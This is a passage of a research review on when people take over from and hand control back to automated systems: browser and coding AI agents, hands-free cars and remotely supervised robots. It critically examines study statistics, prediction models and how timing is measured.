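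The Takeover group matters most for retained control, but it has very little data. Huq, Wang and colleagues report 11 intervention steps out of 131 for this group and 37 out of 296 for the Hands-on group. The average participant's 20 tasks contained about 132 agent steps, so if these counts cover each group's full data, the Takeover group amounts to roughly one person's recordings and the Hands-on group to two people's. A person who hands back control after 3 of 11 takeovers has an observed rate of 27%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 57%, so that person could belong to either group.

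All 20 participants also worked with the same agent, so the study cannot separate a person's style from their reaction to GPT-4o. In the earlier experiment, the same three people made short interventions with GPT-4o and long ones with Llama, and finished far more of the Llama tasks themselves, which suggests that the agent affects how people intervene. Someone in the Takeover group might become Collaborative with a more reliable agent.

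Researchers could use the existing recordings to test whether the styles are personal. They could form the groups from the ten standard tasks alone, then check whether each participant falls into the same group on the ten tasks that participant chose. Most should if the groups are stable. Huq, Wang and colleagues write that the patterns are consistent across tasks but do not report this comparison.

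The latest version of the paper still gives a total of 1,476 human steps, about three times what its averages imply. The stated total of 2,748 agent steps is close to the 2,640 or so that the averages imply, so only the human count seems to be wrong. Perhaps it includes raw clicks and keystrokes that the extension later merged into single actions, though the paper does not say so. People took about 16% of all steps if the averages are right, and 35% if the stated totals are.

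### Predicting when someone will take over

Huq, Wang and colleagues next trained models to predict interventions. Before each agent step, the model receives the task's history, a screenshot, a text description of the page's structure and the agent's proposed action. It then outputs whether the agent should continue or ask the user. The researchers left out the Hands-off group, which had no interventions, and used 1,247 steps for training and 251 for testing. Users had intervened at 37 of the test steps.

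The table gives the main results, with the published precision and recall converted into counts. The three commercial models date from 2024 and 2025, and the table shows their results without examples or extra reasoning.

| Predictor | Step accuracy | Interventions caught, of 37 | False alarms | Perfect Timing Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predict an intervention | 85.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always predict an intervention | 14.7% | 37 | 214 | 0.151 |
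| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 8 | 36 | 0.147 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 16 | 59 | 0.262 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 12 | 55 | 0.293 |
| Gemma 27B, fine-tuned | 85.3% | 8 | 8 | 0.303 |

Fine-tuning clearly reduced false alarms. Fine-tuned Gemma and GPT-4o each caught 8 of the 37 interventions, but Gemma raised 8 false alarms and GPT-4o raised 36. Even so, Gemma's step accuracy was the same as that of a program that never predicts an intervention. The paper's reported improvement of 61.4–63.4% is in percentage points, measured against the same open models before fine-tuning. Gemma scored 23.9% before fine-tuning because its answer at almost every step was to ask the user, so always answering "continue" would have brought the same improvement.

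Since accuracy rewards a model for staying silent, Huq, Wang and colleagues introduced the Perfect Timing Score. For each actual intervention, the formula is

PTS = σ(I − α · Σ d²) / σ(1)

where I is 1 if the model predicts an intervention at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise. The sum covers all false alarms before that step, d is each one's distance from it in steps, and α is 0.2. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and dividing by σ(1), about 0.73, gives a perfect prediction a score of 1.

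Suppose a user takes over at step 5. The printed formula gives these scores:

| Steps at which the model predicts an intervention | Score |
|---|---|
| Step 5 only | 1.00 |
| Steps 4 and 5 | 0.94 |
| None | 0.68 |
| Step 4 only | 0.62 |
| Steps 1 and 5 | 0.14 |
| Every step from 1 to 5 | 0.01 |

Under the printed formula, a model that never predicts an intervention has I = 0 and no false alarms, so it should score σ(0)/σ(1) = 0.5/0.73, or about 0.68. That would be far higher than any score in the paper's results table, which lists 0 for this model. The researchers probably computed the scores by a different rule, perhaps one that gives 0 for any missed intervention.

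That rule would not remove every difficulty. Gemma caught 21.6% of the interventions, so if misses count as 0, a plain average over interventions could not exceed 0.216. The reported 0.303 is possible only because the score is averaged within each task first, which gives more weight to an intervention that is the only one in its task. Readers would need the code to determine how the published values were calculated.

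Fine-tuned Gemma scored 0.303 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.293, a difference too small to mean much. With 37 interventions, one more perfect prediction could raise a plain average by 0.027. Changing the prompt had larger effects. Claude's score fell from 0.293 to 0.164 when it reasoned before answering, and to 0.149 when the prompt included two examples but no reasoning.

The score also counts only the step where one particular user intervened as correct. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people marked the points in agents' runs where someone should intervene, and their agreement on location was barely above chance (0.047, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If people disagree that much, even an excellent model of users in general will often miss the exact step that one user chose. A warning one step early may also be useful, yet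 the printed formula gives it less credit than no warning at all.

The model predicts takeovers but not when the person will give control back. A handback predictor would estimate, after each human step, whether the user is about to press "resume". The recordings mark those moments, but the training and test sets together contain only around 200 interventions, and many manual intervals last one or two steps, so the predictor would have little data to learn from.

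### Ratings of an agent that asks less often

Huq, Wang and colleagues built their predictor into a new version of the extension, PlowPilot, which prompts the user to step in only when it predicts an intervention. They invited the original 20 participants back, of whom four came, and recruited 12 new people. Across six questions on a seven-point scale, these 16 users rated PlowPilot 36.8% higher on average than the original participants had rated CowPilot.

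Both versions used the same agent to carry out the steps, and the researchers attribute the gain entirely to the prediction of interventions. The design does not support so firm a conclusion, because the researchers did not randomly assign users to the two versions. Twelve of the 16 users had never used the old version, and the four who had may have liked it more than the 16 earlier users who did not return. The researchers found no significant difference between newcomers and returning users, but with only four people in one group, a test can miss even large differences. For two of the six questions, they reported the p-values only as "above 0.01", which suggests the values were below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

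The percentage is also an awkward measure for such a scale. Average agreement that the system made them faster rose from 4.05 to 5.25, an increase of 30%. Measured from 1, the lowest possible answer, the same change is an increase of 39%. The difference of 1.2 points is easier to interpret.

Users may have just liked having less to do. The old version expected them to watch every proposed step, whereas the general version of the small model behind PlowPilot called for the user at roughly one step in fifteen on the test data. Comparing PlowPilot with a version that asked equally often but at random moments would show how much of the gain comes from good timing. Only about a fifth of interventions were caught, so timing may account for less of the gain than the paper suggests.

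People's ratings of control can change even when the agent's behaviour does not. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), 37 participants supervised the same replayed agent run through two interfaces. They rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with one and 4.63 with the other. This is a valid finding about interfaces, but it means that higher ratings cannot replace a record of what users did.

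*Morae* (2025), a smaller study, found preferences similar to those in PlowPilot. Compared with Operator and another browser agent, all ten participants preferred an agent that paused when a choice was theirs to make. They also wanted to see how confident the agent was, to decide when to interrupt it. Neither these preferences nor the PlowPilot ratings show whether people gave control back more often or sooner. PlowPilot's action logs could show this, and comparing handback rates between its two versions would be more informative than the questionnaire.

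### How often people interrupt a coding agent

The largest published data set on interruptions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 to early 2026. Its unit is the turn, which begins when the agent starts working on a user's message and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

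Users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9%. More experienced users also let the agent do more without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

The two trends are consistent because approval and interruption are alternative ways to supervise an agent. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one before it happens and have no need to interrupt, while users who approve everything in advance can only stop the agent while it is running. Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still actively monitoring the agent.

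That is plausible, but the curves compare people with different levels of experience, who also differ in other ways. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the middle of February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably also had harder tasks, which Anthropic acknowledges as another possible reason for more interruptions. Step-by-step approval was also the product's default, which pushed beginners towards it.

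Anthropic's model Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common groups were:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had received enough help to proceed independently | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

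The list covers 68% of interruptions. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the classification against the underlying sessions, so small differences between the shares deserve little weight.

### Why an interruption is not a takeover

Most of the reasons in the table do not involve the person doing any of the task. For example, a user who stops the agent, types "use the existing database" and lets it continue has only given it an instruction.

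The interruptions most likely to be takeovers are the 7% in which users wanted to take the next step themselves, which might be testing the program by hand, deploying it, or committing the code (saving it to the project's history). In another 7%, users had received enough help and may also have continued by hand. Together these make up 14% of interruptions. For users who interrupt 9% of turns, that would be about 1.3% of all turns, assuming their reasons match the average.

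Interruption counts don't measure how often people take over from Claude Code, because many takeovers involve no interruption. For example, after the agent finishes a function and ends its turn, the user might correct two lines in an editor and then ask the agent to write tests. The user has taken over and handed back control without adding to the interruption count. Manual work between turns is probably common in programming, where people have the files open.

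Anthropic's published figures also cannot give a handback rate, because they do not record manual intervals or what followed them. A user who interrupts the agent because they want to run the tests themselves might send it a new request ten minutes later, finish the work alone, or close the session and resume the task in a new one the next day. The 7% figure does not distinguish these outcomes, and treating it as a rate of retained control would assume that nobody in that group ever returned to the agent.

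Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* has the same limitation. It combines Claude Code activity records with GitHub code changes from spring 2026 and divides sessions at each human input. According to its notes, the data cannot distinguish a user interrupting the agent from one adding information. Such records therefore cannot reliably identify interruptions, let alone measure the manual interval.

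People who stop a coding agent also sometimes have to find out what it has done before they can continue the work or hand it back. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) examined 30 public reports of incidents with three coding-agent products. People usually noticed the problem after the agent had already changed something, and stopping it often left files or systems in an unstable condition. Recovery often depended on deciding which record of the current state to trust. The 30 cases do not show how common these problems are, because people publish reports about things that went badly.

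### Newer data, up to November 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the browser recordings with a model from late 2026. Newer data exist for coding agents, and *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to independently repeating Anthropic's analysis. It collects sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish them. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, with about 69% of the data from Claude Code.

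These developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users and half its figure for experienced ones. The rate stayed stable from February to September, even as the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%. Interruptions may have persisted despite better agents because people gave the agents more to do.

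The two sources differ on whether the agent or the person stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, while people interrupted in 3.5–5.2%, depending on how the work was divided. Volunteers who publish their sessions may work differently from the average customer, and the two teams used different methods to recognise a clarifying question. If the lower rate of questions is right, it matters for handbacks, because an agent that seldom asks leaves people to work out when to step in.

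Most objections come after the agent has finished its turn. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back in 45.7% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Pushback and interruptions together account for about half of all turns. Measuring dissatisfaction by interruptions alone therefore misses around nine tenths of it. When users push back, they tell the agent what to change and the agent changes it, so pushback is not a takeover.

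Unlike Anthropic's figures, the collection records who wrote each line of committed code. In 34% of sessions, both the person and the agent contributed lines, which is direct evidence of manual work that a count of interruptions would miss. In another 25%, the person wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other things, such as explaining code or finding errors. People deleted or left out nearly 30% of agent-written code, and the breakdown leaves only about 3% for lines that a person rewrote.

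A handback rate still can't be calculated from authorship, which shows who wrote each line but not the order in which the person and the agent worked. If a file contains 40 lines from a person and 60 from the agent, the person may have written theirs before the session, in the middle of it or at the end. Only the middle case includes both a takeover and a handback. Saving a copy of the files at the start and end of every turn would show the order. A change between the end of one turn and the start of the next would indicate a manual interval, which would end with the agent's next action.

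After some interruptions in the collection, the user clearly never handed control back to the agent within the session. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that users commonly interrupted the agent and ended the session before it had produced anything useful. It is unknown whether those users then did the work themselves, started a new session or dropped the task.

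Developers' accounts suggest that supervision remains common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey published in November 2026, found that 57% reported watching the agent's output and intervening when needed, mostly because it had departed from what they wanted or gone beyond the request. Here too, "intervening" can mean typing a correction. The answers resemble the browser users' complaints about unwanted choices more than their complaints about agents stuck in a drop-down menu. If agents' technical failures become rarer, disagreements about intent may cause a larger share of interventions, and a person can often settle those by typing a sentence instead of taking over.

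The February figures on automatic approval describe an older version of the product. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action, the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change by reporting that users had been approving 97% of permission requests and that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests. New users now begin with the freedom that experienced users used to grant gradually, so the rise from 20% to over 40% is no longer a guide to how trust develops. Interruption rates from before and after August are also hard to compare, because a person who never sees a permission request has to interrupt to refuse an action.

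Each interruption matters more when agents run for longer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four user messages, and each message led to an average of around ten agent actions. At an interruption rate of 5–9% per turn, that is roughly one interruption every three to five sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. These shares measure who made the decisions, not who carried them out, so a user who decided how to do something may not have edited any files.

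In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. If one of these users stops an agent and sends it nothing for twenty minutes, they may be doing its task by hand or they may be busy with the other agents. A researcher who has only that agent's action log can't distinguish the two, and would count time spent on the other agents as a long manual interval.

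One experiment tested models from late 2026, but with simulated users instead of real ones. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) extracted what each user had wanted and objected to from recorded coding sessions, then had a language model play that user with new agents. They replayed 58 tasks with five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and scored each agent on how much of the work it completed and how many messages the simulated user had to send. The best model depended on how users specified their wishes, for example whether they gave the details at the start or along the way.

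This method could eventually show how a better agent changes the need for human help on the same task. Recordings of real people could show this only if those people repeated their work. At present, however, the simulated user requests work that the real person never asked for in 52% of replays. Simulated users also can only send messages, not edit files, so the replays contain no takeovers or handbacks. To study handbacks, Kim and colleagues would need recordings of real people editing code and then choosing whether to let the agent continue, and a simulated user built from those recordings that can do the same.

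## How long do people take to return control to a car or a robot?

Drivers usually hand back control within three to six seconds of a signal that the automation is ready. Owners of a hands-free car on American highways, who decided for themselves when to switch the system back on, typically took 49 seconds, excluding those who did not switch it back on during the trip. Simulator studies with a prompt measure how quickly a willing person responds, whereas records from real cars also include the time a driver needs to finish a manoeuvre, wait for traffic to clear or decide whether to use the automation at all.

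### Both directions in the simulator

*Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control* (Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, 2016) describes a University of Iowa study that timed 20 drivers in a simulator with a complete car inside a moving dome. While the automation drove, the participants answered trivia questions on a tablet and could earn $15 for a good score. Each person made two half-hour drives. In one, the car prompted the driver to take over for roadworks, missing lane markings, a sharp curve and a slow vehicle ahead. In the other, it did so only for the slow vehicle. After each event, a sound and a message indicated that the automation was available again. Both drives also ended with a takeover to leave the highway.

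Drivers needed 4.13 seconds on average to take over after an alert and 5.31 seconds to hand back control after the cue. The standard deviation was 1.04 seconds for takeovers and 3.15 seconds for handbacks, so handback times varied about three times as much.

A likely reason is that a takeover alert comes with a deadline, while drivers can ignore a handback cue and keep driving. After a takeover alert, drivers had 5 or 10 seconds before they reached the problem. When the car warned them 30 seconds before the highway exit, in three stages of increasing urgency, the largest group used most of that time, waiting about 22 seconds, until just after the last and most urgent alert.

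The time that drivers spent in manual control depended mainly on the event:

| Event | Mean time in manual control | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Slow vehicle ahead | 24.7 s | 5.2 s |
| Roadworks | 32.1 s | 5.2 s |
| Missing lane markings | 41.8 s | 5.7 s |
| Sharp curve | 89.7 s | 17.0 s |

The report also gives 56.7 seconds for the highway exit, but the drive ended there, so that interval includes no handback. In the other events, the average delay of 5.3 seconds after the cue made up about a fifth of the manual interval for the slow vehicle and only 6% for the curve. The design of the road largely determined the rest of the interval. A long manual interval in such a study is therefore weak evidence that a driver was reluctant to return control.

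Some of these intervals were also short compared with the time drivers need to return to normal driving after physically taking over, which Schwarz and colleagues estimate at 15 to 25 seconds. With the slow vehicle, people handed back control after about 25 seconds, so some of them had barely returned to normal driving.

The average of 5.31 seconds excludes every handback that took more than 20 seconds. Schwarz and colleagues treated these as outliers and did not say how many there were. The excluded drivers may have missed the cue, or they may have been the ones who did not want to give control back, which would make them relevant to a study of retained control.

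The manual times give a rough idea of how many handbacks were excluded, provided that they include the slow cases. Their standard deviation is between 5 and 6 seconds for three of the four events. If one driver in twenty had waited an extra 20 seconds, that alone would produce a spread of about this size, so there were probably few exclusions. If the excluded handbacks made up one in twenty and took 30 seconds each, including them would raise the average from 5.3 to 6.5 seconds. The cut-off probably changes the typical time little, but it removes the slowest handbacks.

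### When there is no emergency

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied routine changes of control, with no obstacle ahead. Their 26 participants drove a simulated highway at 70 mph. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice said either "please resume control" or "automation available", and the driver pressed a button on a tablet in the centre console. While the automation was on, drivers watched the road in one condition and read a magazine in the other. They were told to follow a prompt only when they felt safe doing so.

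In *Transition to Manual* (2017), Eriksson, Banks and Stanton then gave the same prompts to 12 people driving a Tesla Model S on two English motorways. An experimenter in the back seat controlled the prompts, and a safety driver sat in front. The table combines the road results with the fuller simulator figures from Eriksson's *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017). Each cell gives the median response time, the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the times), and the fastest and slowest times.

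| Condition | Takeover after the prompt | Handback after the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, watching the road | 4.57 s; 1.63 s; 1.98–25.75 s | 4.20 s; 1.96 s; 2.82–23.88 s |
| Simulator, reading | 6.06 s; 2.39 s; 3.18–20.99 s | 4.41 s; 1.80 s; 2.93–23.22 s |
| Motorway, Tesla | 3.08 s; 1.16 s; 1.21–15.41 s | 3.18 s; 2.83 s; 1.33–25.16 s |

Reading delayed takeovers by about 1.5 seconds but made no significant difference to handback times. This makes sense because participants read only while the automation was driving. They had to put the magazine down and look at the road before taking over, but by the time the car offered to drive again, they had been driving by hand for half a minute. The readers' median handback time was slightly longer than that of people who had only watched the road, so there was no sign that the magazine tempted them to hand back sooner.

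Drivers in the Tesla handed back control about a second faster than drivers in the simulator. Eriksson and colleagues attribute most of the difference to real driving and less to the controls and the drivers' experience, but these explanations cannot be separated in this study. Tesla drivers pulled a stalk beside the steering wheel twice, which they could do without looking, while simulator drivers had to find the correct button on a touch screen. Unlike the simulator drivers, all the Tesla drivers had extra driver training and had used driver assistance before.

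The paper reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulator and road handback times, calculated after sorting each set of times from shortest to longest. Two sorted lists always rise together, so almost any two sets of reaction times would correlate strongly. The result shows that the two distributions have a similar shape, with many quick responses and a few slow ones. It does not show that a person who hands back control quickly in a simulator also does so in a car, and different people took part in the two settings.

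On the motorway, as in Iowa, people varied more when returning control than when taking it. The middle half of the handback times spanned 2.83 seconds, compared with 1.16 seconds for takeovers. Some of the extra variation may come from the car, because Autopilot, the Tesla's driver-assistance system, can fail to engage, for example when lane markings are missing. The researchers stopped timing when the car's display showed the new mode, so a driver who pulled the stalk promptly but had to try again would appear slow.

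Eriksson argues that designing for the median driver excludes many others, and recommends designing for the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile instead. This matters most where handbacks have a time limit. If a lane is reserved for automated cars and drivers have five seconds to switch before the entrance, many of those in the simulator would still have been driving by hand when they reached it, even though the median time was 4.2 seconds.

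### Training helps with the first handback

In *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020) tested whether people return control sooner if they have learned about the system beforehand. They divided 84 people with little or no knowledge of automated cars into four equal groups. One group received no training. The other three spent about an hour learning about the car, one from a video, one in virtual reality with a hand-held game controller, and one in virtual reality with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone then drove a simulator in three blocks, each with one handback and two takeovers, and watched a nature series whenever the automation was on.

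At the first handback, the untrained group took significantly longer than the trained groups. By the second, the difference had disappeared. The type of training made no detectable difference to handback time at any point, even between an hour with a steering wheel and pedals and an hour of video. The paper shows handback times only in a chart, but it gives numbers for takeovers, which improved in a similar way. For routine takeovers, the untrained group's average fell from 4.17 to 2.81 seconds by the third attempt, close to the steering-wheel group's average of 2.97 seconds on its first.

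One handback therefore sped drivers up about as much as an hour of instruction did. The untrained drivers probably had to work out what the message meant and which button to press, and they needed to do this only once. The Iowa drivers may have done something similar. With the less capable automation, they took longer to hand back control after the slow vehicle if they met it on their first drive instead of their second. Drive order significantly affected handback time only in this event, so the result may be due to chance.

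First handbacks still matter outside the laboratory, because someone who rents an automated car may make only a few. An average over many repetitions describes people who have already learned the procedure. This applies to the averages from the Southampton simulator, where each drive included about a dozen handbacks.

### What a response to a cue can show

In each of these experiments, the driver was told when to return control. The measured time therefore covers only noticing the cue, understanding it, checking that the road is safe, finding the control and operating it. This time is useful to designers, who can shorten it with a clearer message or a better-placed button. It is also a reasonable estimate of the shortest time a car should allow for a planned return.

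The time people take to return control after a prompt is weak evidence of whether they want to return it. Suppose two drivers have just steered through roadworks. Left alone, one would switch the automation on at once, and the other would drive by hand for another ten minutes. If both are cooperative participants and a voice says "automation available", both may press the button after four seconds. The prompt then hides the difference in how long they would have chosen to keep control. For the same reason, the handback rate in such a study would be near 100%.

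Ebnali and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They told participants to press the button as soon as the request appeared, but note that drivers on real roads often decide to return control themselves, without a request. Participants in the Southampton studies were told to comply only when it felt safe, which left slightly more room for judgement. Some of the responses of more than 20 seconds may have come from drivers waiting until it felt safe, and others from drivers who did not hear the prompt. Asking drivers after each slow response would have distinguished the two.

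Researchers could repeat these experiments with a silent icon that appears when the automation becomes available, tell participants that using it is optional, and let them drive on for several minutes. Comparing the results with those for the spoken prompt in the same simulator would show how much of the delay on real roads comes from having a choice and how much from traffic and the route.

### How soon owners switch the system on again

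The largest set of drivers' free choices comes from General Motors. *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, analysed data from 2,642 Cadillacs between February 2020 and April 2021. Super Cruise steers and controls speed on mapped highways. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road, and a camera checks that they do.

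The cars recorded 304,376 periods with the system on. Half lasted less than 2.6 minutes, and 15% lasted 24 seconds or less. When drivers switched the system back on before turning off the engine, the median manual interval was 49 seconds. Control therefore changed often in these cars, and many manual intervals were about as long as those in the Iowa study.

The median of 49 seconds covers only the manual intervals that ended in a handback. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers switch the system off 100 times and switch it on again in 60 of those cases, half of them within 49 seconds. After 49 seconds, control has gone back in 30 cases out of 100, not 50. The paper does not give the real share of intervals that ended in a handback, so the fleet data do not show how often drivers return control, only how soon they do so when they do.

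The gap also includes time when the driver could not have switched the system on. Super Cruise issued one takeover request per 8.8 minutes of use, and 58% of these requests came because the car had reached the limits of the conditions it was designed for, such as the end of a mapped road. The driver then had to wait until the system was available again. Other gaps began when the driver chose to switch the system off. At that request rate, the total hours of use imply about 174,000 requests, so at least 43% of the periods of use contained none. LeBlanc and colleagues do not report separate gaps for the two cases, which could differ greatly.

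Limited availability only partly explains why drivers did not use Super Cruise. When the conditions for using it were met, they had it on for 45% of the distance. This figure probably overstates how readily people use the system, because one of the conditions was that the driver had already enabled adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Across all motorway driving, the share was 18%.

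The odds that a driver used Super Cruise at all on a stretch of motorway were 0.38 times as high when the whole stretch was congested as when none of it was, after adjusting for other factors such as rain and darkness. A driver who takes over as traffic thickens may therefore keep control until it clears. This third kind of waiting can last much longer than operating the button or waiting for the system to become available.

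### Short corrections and highway exits

The 49-second median excludes most of the shortest returns. In 57% of the periods with Super Cruise on, the driver steered against the system at least once, for instance to change lanes. The car then temporarily suspended its own steering without ending the period. That amounts to at least 173,000 steering takeovers, and 85% of such takeovers lasted no more than nine seconds. The car resumed steering when the driver stopped steering, without the driver having to press a button.

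How quickly people return control to a car depends on whether these corrections count as handbacks. If they do, a large share of returns take only a few seconds and need no separate decision. If only a full switch-off counts, the typical return takes most of a minute. The cars in this fleet could not change lanes by themselves. Super Cruise has offered automatic lane changes since the 2021 model year, so newer cars may need fewer such corrections.

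Many highway takeovers cannot lead to an early handback because the driver is about to leave the highway. In *Takeover Context Matters*, Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) used recordings from eight drivers with Super Cruise and eight with Tesla's Autopilot. They checked whether the car reached a slip road or a minor road within a minute of each takeover, and stopped checking if the driver switched the system back on first. If we add up their groups, the car reached one of these roads after 55 of 140 Super Cruise takeovers (39%) and 221 of 524 Autopilot takeovers (42%).

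Most of these drivers kept control because they were leaving the highway, not because they disliked the automation. Leaving the highway is a competing event, like finishing the purchase in the browser, and a study that counted it as a refusal to hand back control would greatly exaggerate how often people choose to keep driving by hand.

Yang and colleagues mention earlier work that divides changes of control into strategic, manoeuvre and control ones. These terms come from a common description of driving as choosing a route, carrying out manoeuvres such as lane changes, and making moment-to-moment adjustments. The division suggests that handback times vary widely, since a driver who takes over to change lanes can return control within seconds, but one who takes over to follow another route may have no chance to do so for the rest of the trip. An average over all takeovers mixes these cases,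 so it will differ between a commuter with one exit and a long-distance driver who overtakes often.

Yang and colleagues kept only takeovers followed by at least ten seconds of manual driving, so their recordings exclude the fastest returns. All 16 drivers were men, most of them middle-aged. The fleet data cover many more people but include no video, so they cannot show what a driver was doing during those 49 seconds. A study combining the two approaches would record the reason for each takeover and follow it until the driver switched the system on again or left the road. This would answer most of the open questions about cars.

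### Where drivers look after handing back

After the Iowa drivers returned control to the car, they looked away from the road and back at the trivia questions. The researchers measured the share of time each driver spent looking at the road ahead over a moving 17-second window, and estimated when it would fall to 10%. Younger drivers generally reached 10% sooner. Older women took longer on their first drive but much less time on their second.

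The experiment encouraged this behaviour. Participants expected money for a good score, so they had a reason to return to the tablet, and the simulated system allowed them to do other things while it drove. The finding shows that people look away after a handback when they are allowed to. It is weaker evidence about what drivers do when they have nothing else to do or must keep monitoring.

The measure also makes the change look slower than it was. Suppose a driver who has been looking at the road 70% of the time hands back control and never looks up again. If the moving period covers the previous 17 seconds, it still includes glances from before the handover, so the share drops to 10% only after 14.6 seconds. A measured delay of about 15 seconds could therefore mean that the driver looked away immediately.

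Looking away is a problem in a car like the Cadillac because the driver is still responsible for watching the road. LeBlanc and colleagues found that the camera system warned drivers to pay attention in 47% of the periods with Super Cruise on. (The paper's summary gives 57%, possibly a confusion with the figure for steering corrections.) Some of these warnings came when the camera lost track of a driver who was watching the road. The paper does not report how soon after a handback the warnings came, so it is unclear whether attention drops as soon as the driver returns control to the car or fades later.

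Drivers also look away from the road when control passes the other way, from car to driver. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) studied 265 occasions when Super Cruise switched itself off, among 14 people who each drove a Cadillac for a month. The median share of glances at the road fell from 91% before the switch-off to 69% after it, while glances at the instrument display increased. The researchers suggest that drivers were looking for information about what had happened. A driver who hands back control may also glance at the display to check that the system is on, so a short look away from the road can be part of a careful handback. The Iowa measure counts both this check and a return to the trivia game as not looking at the road.

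### Robots and their remote operators

Timings like those for cars are scarce for robots. In its replays of remotely supervised robots in cities, *AURA* varied the assumed length of a takeover and did not time when operators gave control back. The results for drivers are a poor substitute because a driver stays in the car whoever is steering, and at 70 mph either the driver or the car has to steer at every moment. A remote operator can often leave a robot standing still, think for a while, and then hand back control or turn to another robot.

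The number of robots that one person can supervise depends on this delay. Suppose each robot needs help once every ten minutes and each repair takes 30 seconds. If the operator hands back control 5 seconds after the repair, each takeover lasts 35 seconds, and one person could serve at most 17 robots, even if the requests never overlapped. If the operator waits 50 seconds, as the Cadillac drivers typically did between periods of use, each takeover lasts 80 seconds and the limit falls to 7, although the repairs take no longer.

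Unlike a driver, an operator with a queue of waiting robots also has a reason to return control quickly. This could shorten handback times, but it could equally lead operators to return control before checking that the robot can continue. If researchers measured only speed, both effects would look like improvements.

Some robot experiments let the operator switch between remote control and autonomy at any time. Operators choose more freely here than in the driving simulators, because no voice tells them when to switch. Suitable measures are the number of switches, the time spent in each mode and how well the task went. As with web agents, frequent switching may only mean that the robot keeps failing, and handback time should be measured from when the robot is able to resume.

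### Where each clock starts

The published figures range from about 3 to 90 seconds largely because the studies start their clocks at different moments.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz and colleagues, response to cue | Cue that the automation is available | Car back in automated mode | Mean 5.3 s, without times over 20 s |
| Schwarz and colleagues, manual time | Takeover | Car back in automated mode | Means of 25–90 s, depending on the event |
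| Eriksson and Stanton, simulator | Start of the prompt | Driver presses the button | Median 4.2–4.4 s |
| Eriksson and colleagues, motorway | Prompt on a tablet | Car's display shows the new mode | Median 3.2 s |
| Ebnali and colleagues | Message that the automation is available | Driver gives up control | Untrained group slower the first time |
| LeBlanc and colleagues, switching on again | End of one period of use | Start of the next in the same trip | Median 49 s |
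| LeBlanc and colleagues, steering correction | Driver steers against the system | Correction ends | 85% within 9 s |

How quickly drivers appear to return control depends on when timing starts. In the slow-vehicle event in Iowa, drivers returned control about 25 seconds after taking over. Across all events, they returned it about 5 seconds after the cue. If the delay after the slow vehicle was typical, the cue came roughly 20 seconds into the manual interval. The 25 seconds is about eight times the 3.2 seconds from the English motorways, but most of the difference is the time it took to pass the slow vehicle, not reluctance to give up the wheel.

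For a web or coding agent that waits silently until the user presses "resume", the closest comparison is the 49 seconds from the Cadillacs, because nothing told those drivers when to return control. If the agent announces that it is ready to continue, the simulator figures are more relevant, though a user at a desk has no traffic to watch and can take as long as they like to answer.

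## Why do some people keep control after stepping in?

People who keep control after a takeover may trust themselves more than the agent, remember its last failure, expect to finish sooner alone, or want to do the work themselves. Each explanation has some experimental support, but most of the experiments tested whether people use automation at all. Hardly any covered the decision whether to hand a task back after stepping in.

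### Trust weighed against self-confidence

The best-known evidence comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant. The doctoral thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments in which operators could use automatic or manual control. The simulation included brief and continuous faults, and operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant manually. Lee and Neville Moray's journal articles of 1992 and 1994 made the work widely known.

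Operators' choices between manual and automatic control matched their trust in the controller combined with their confidence in their own skill. On a ten-point scale, someone who rates the controller at 6 and their own skill at 8 would work by hand, while someone who rates the controller at 4 and their own skill at 2 would leave it on automatic, despite trusting it less.

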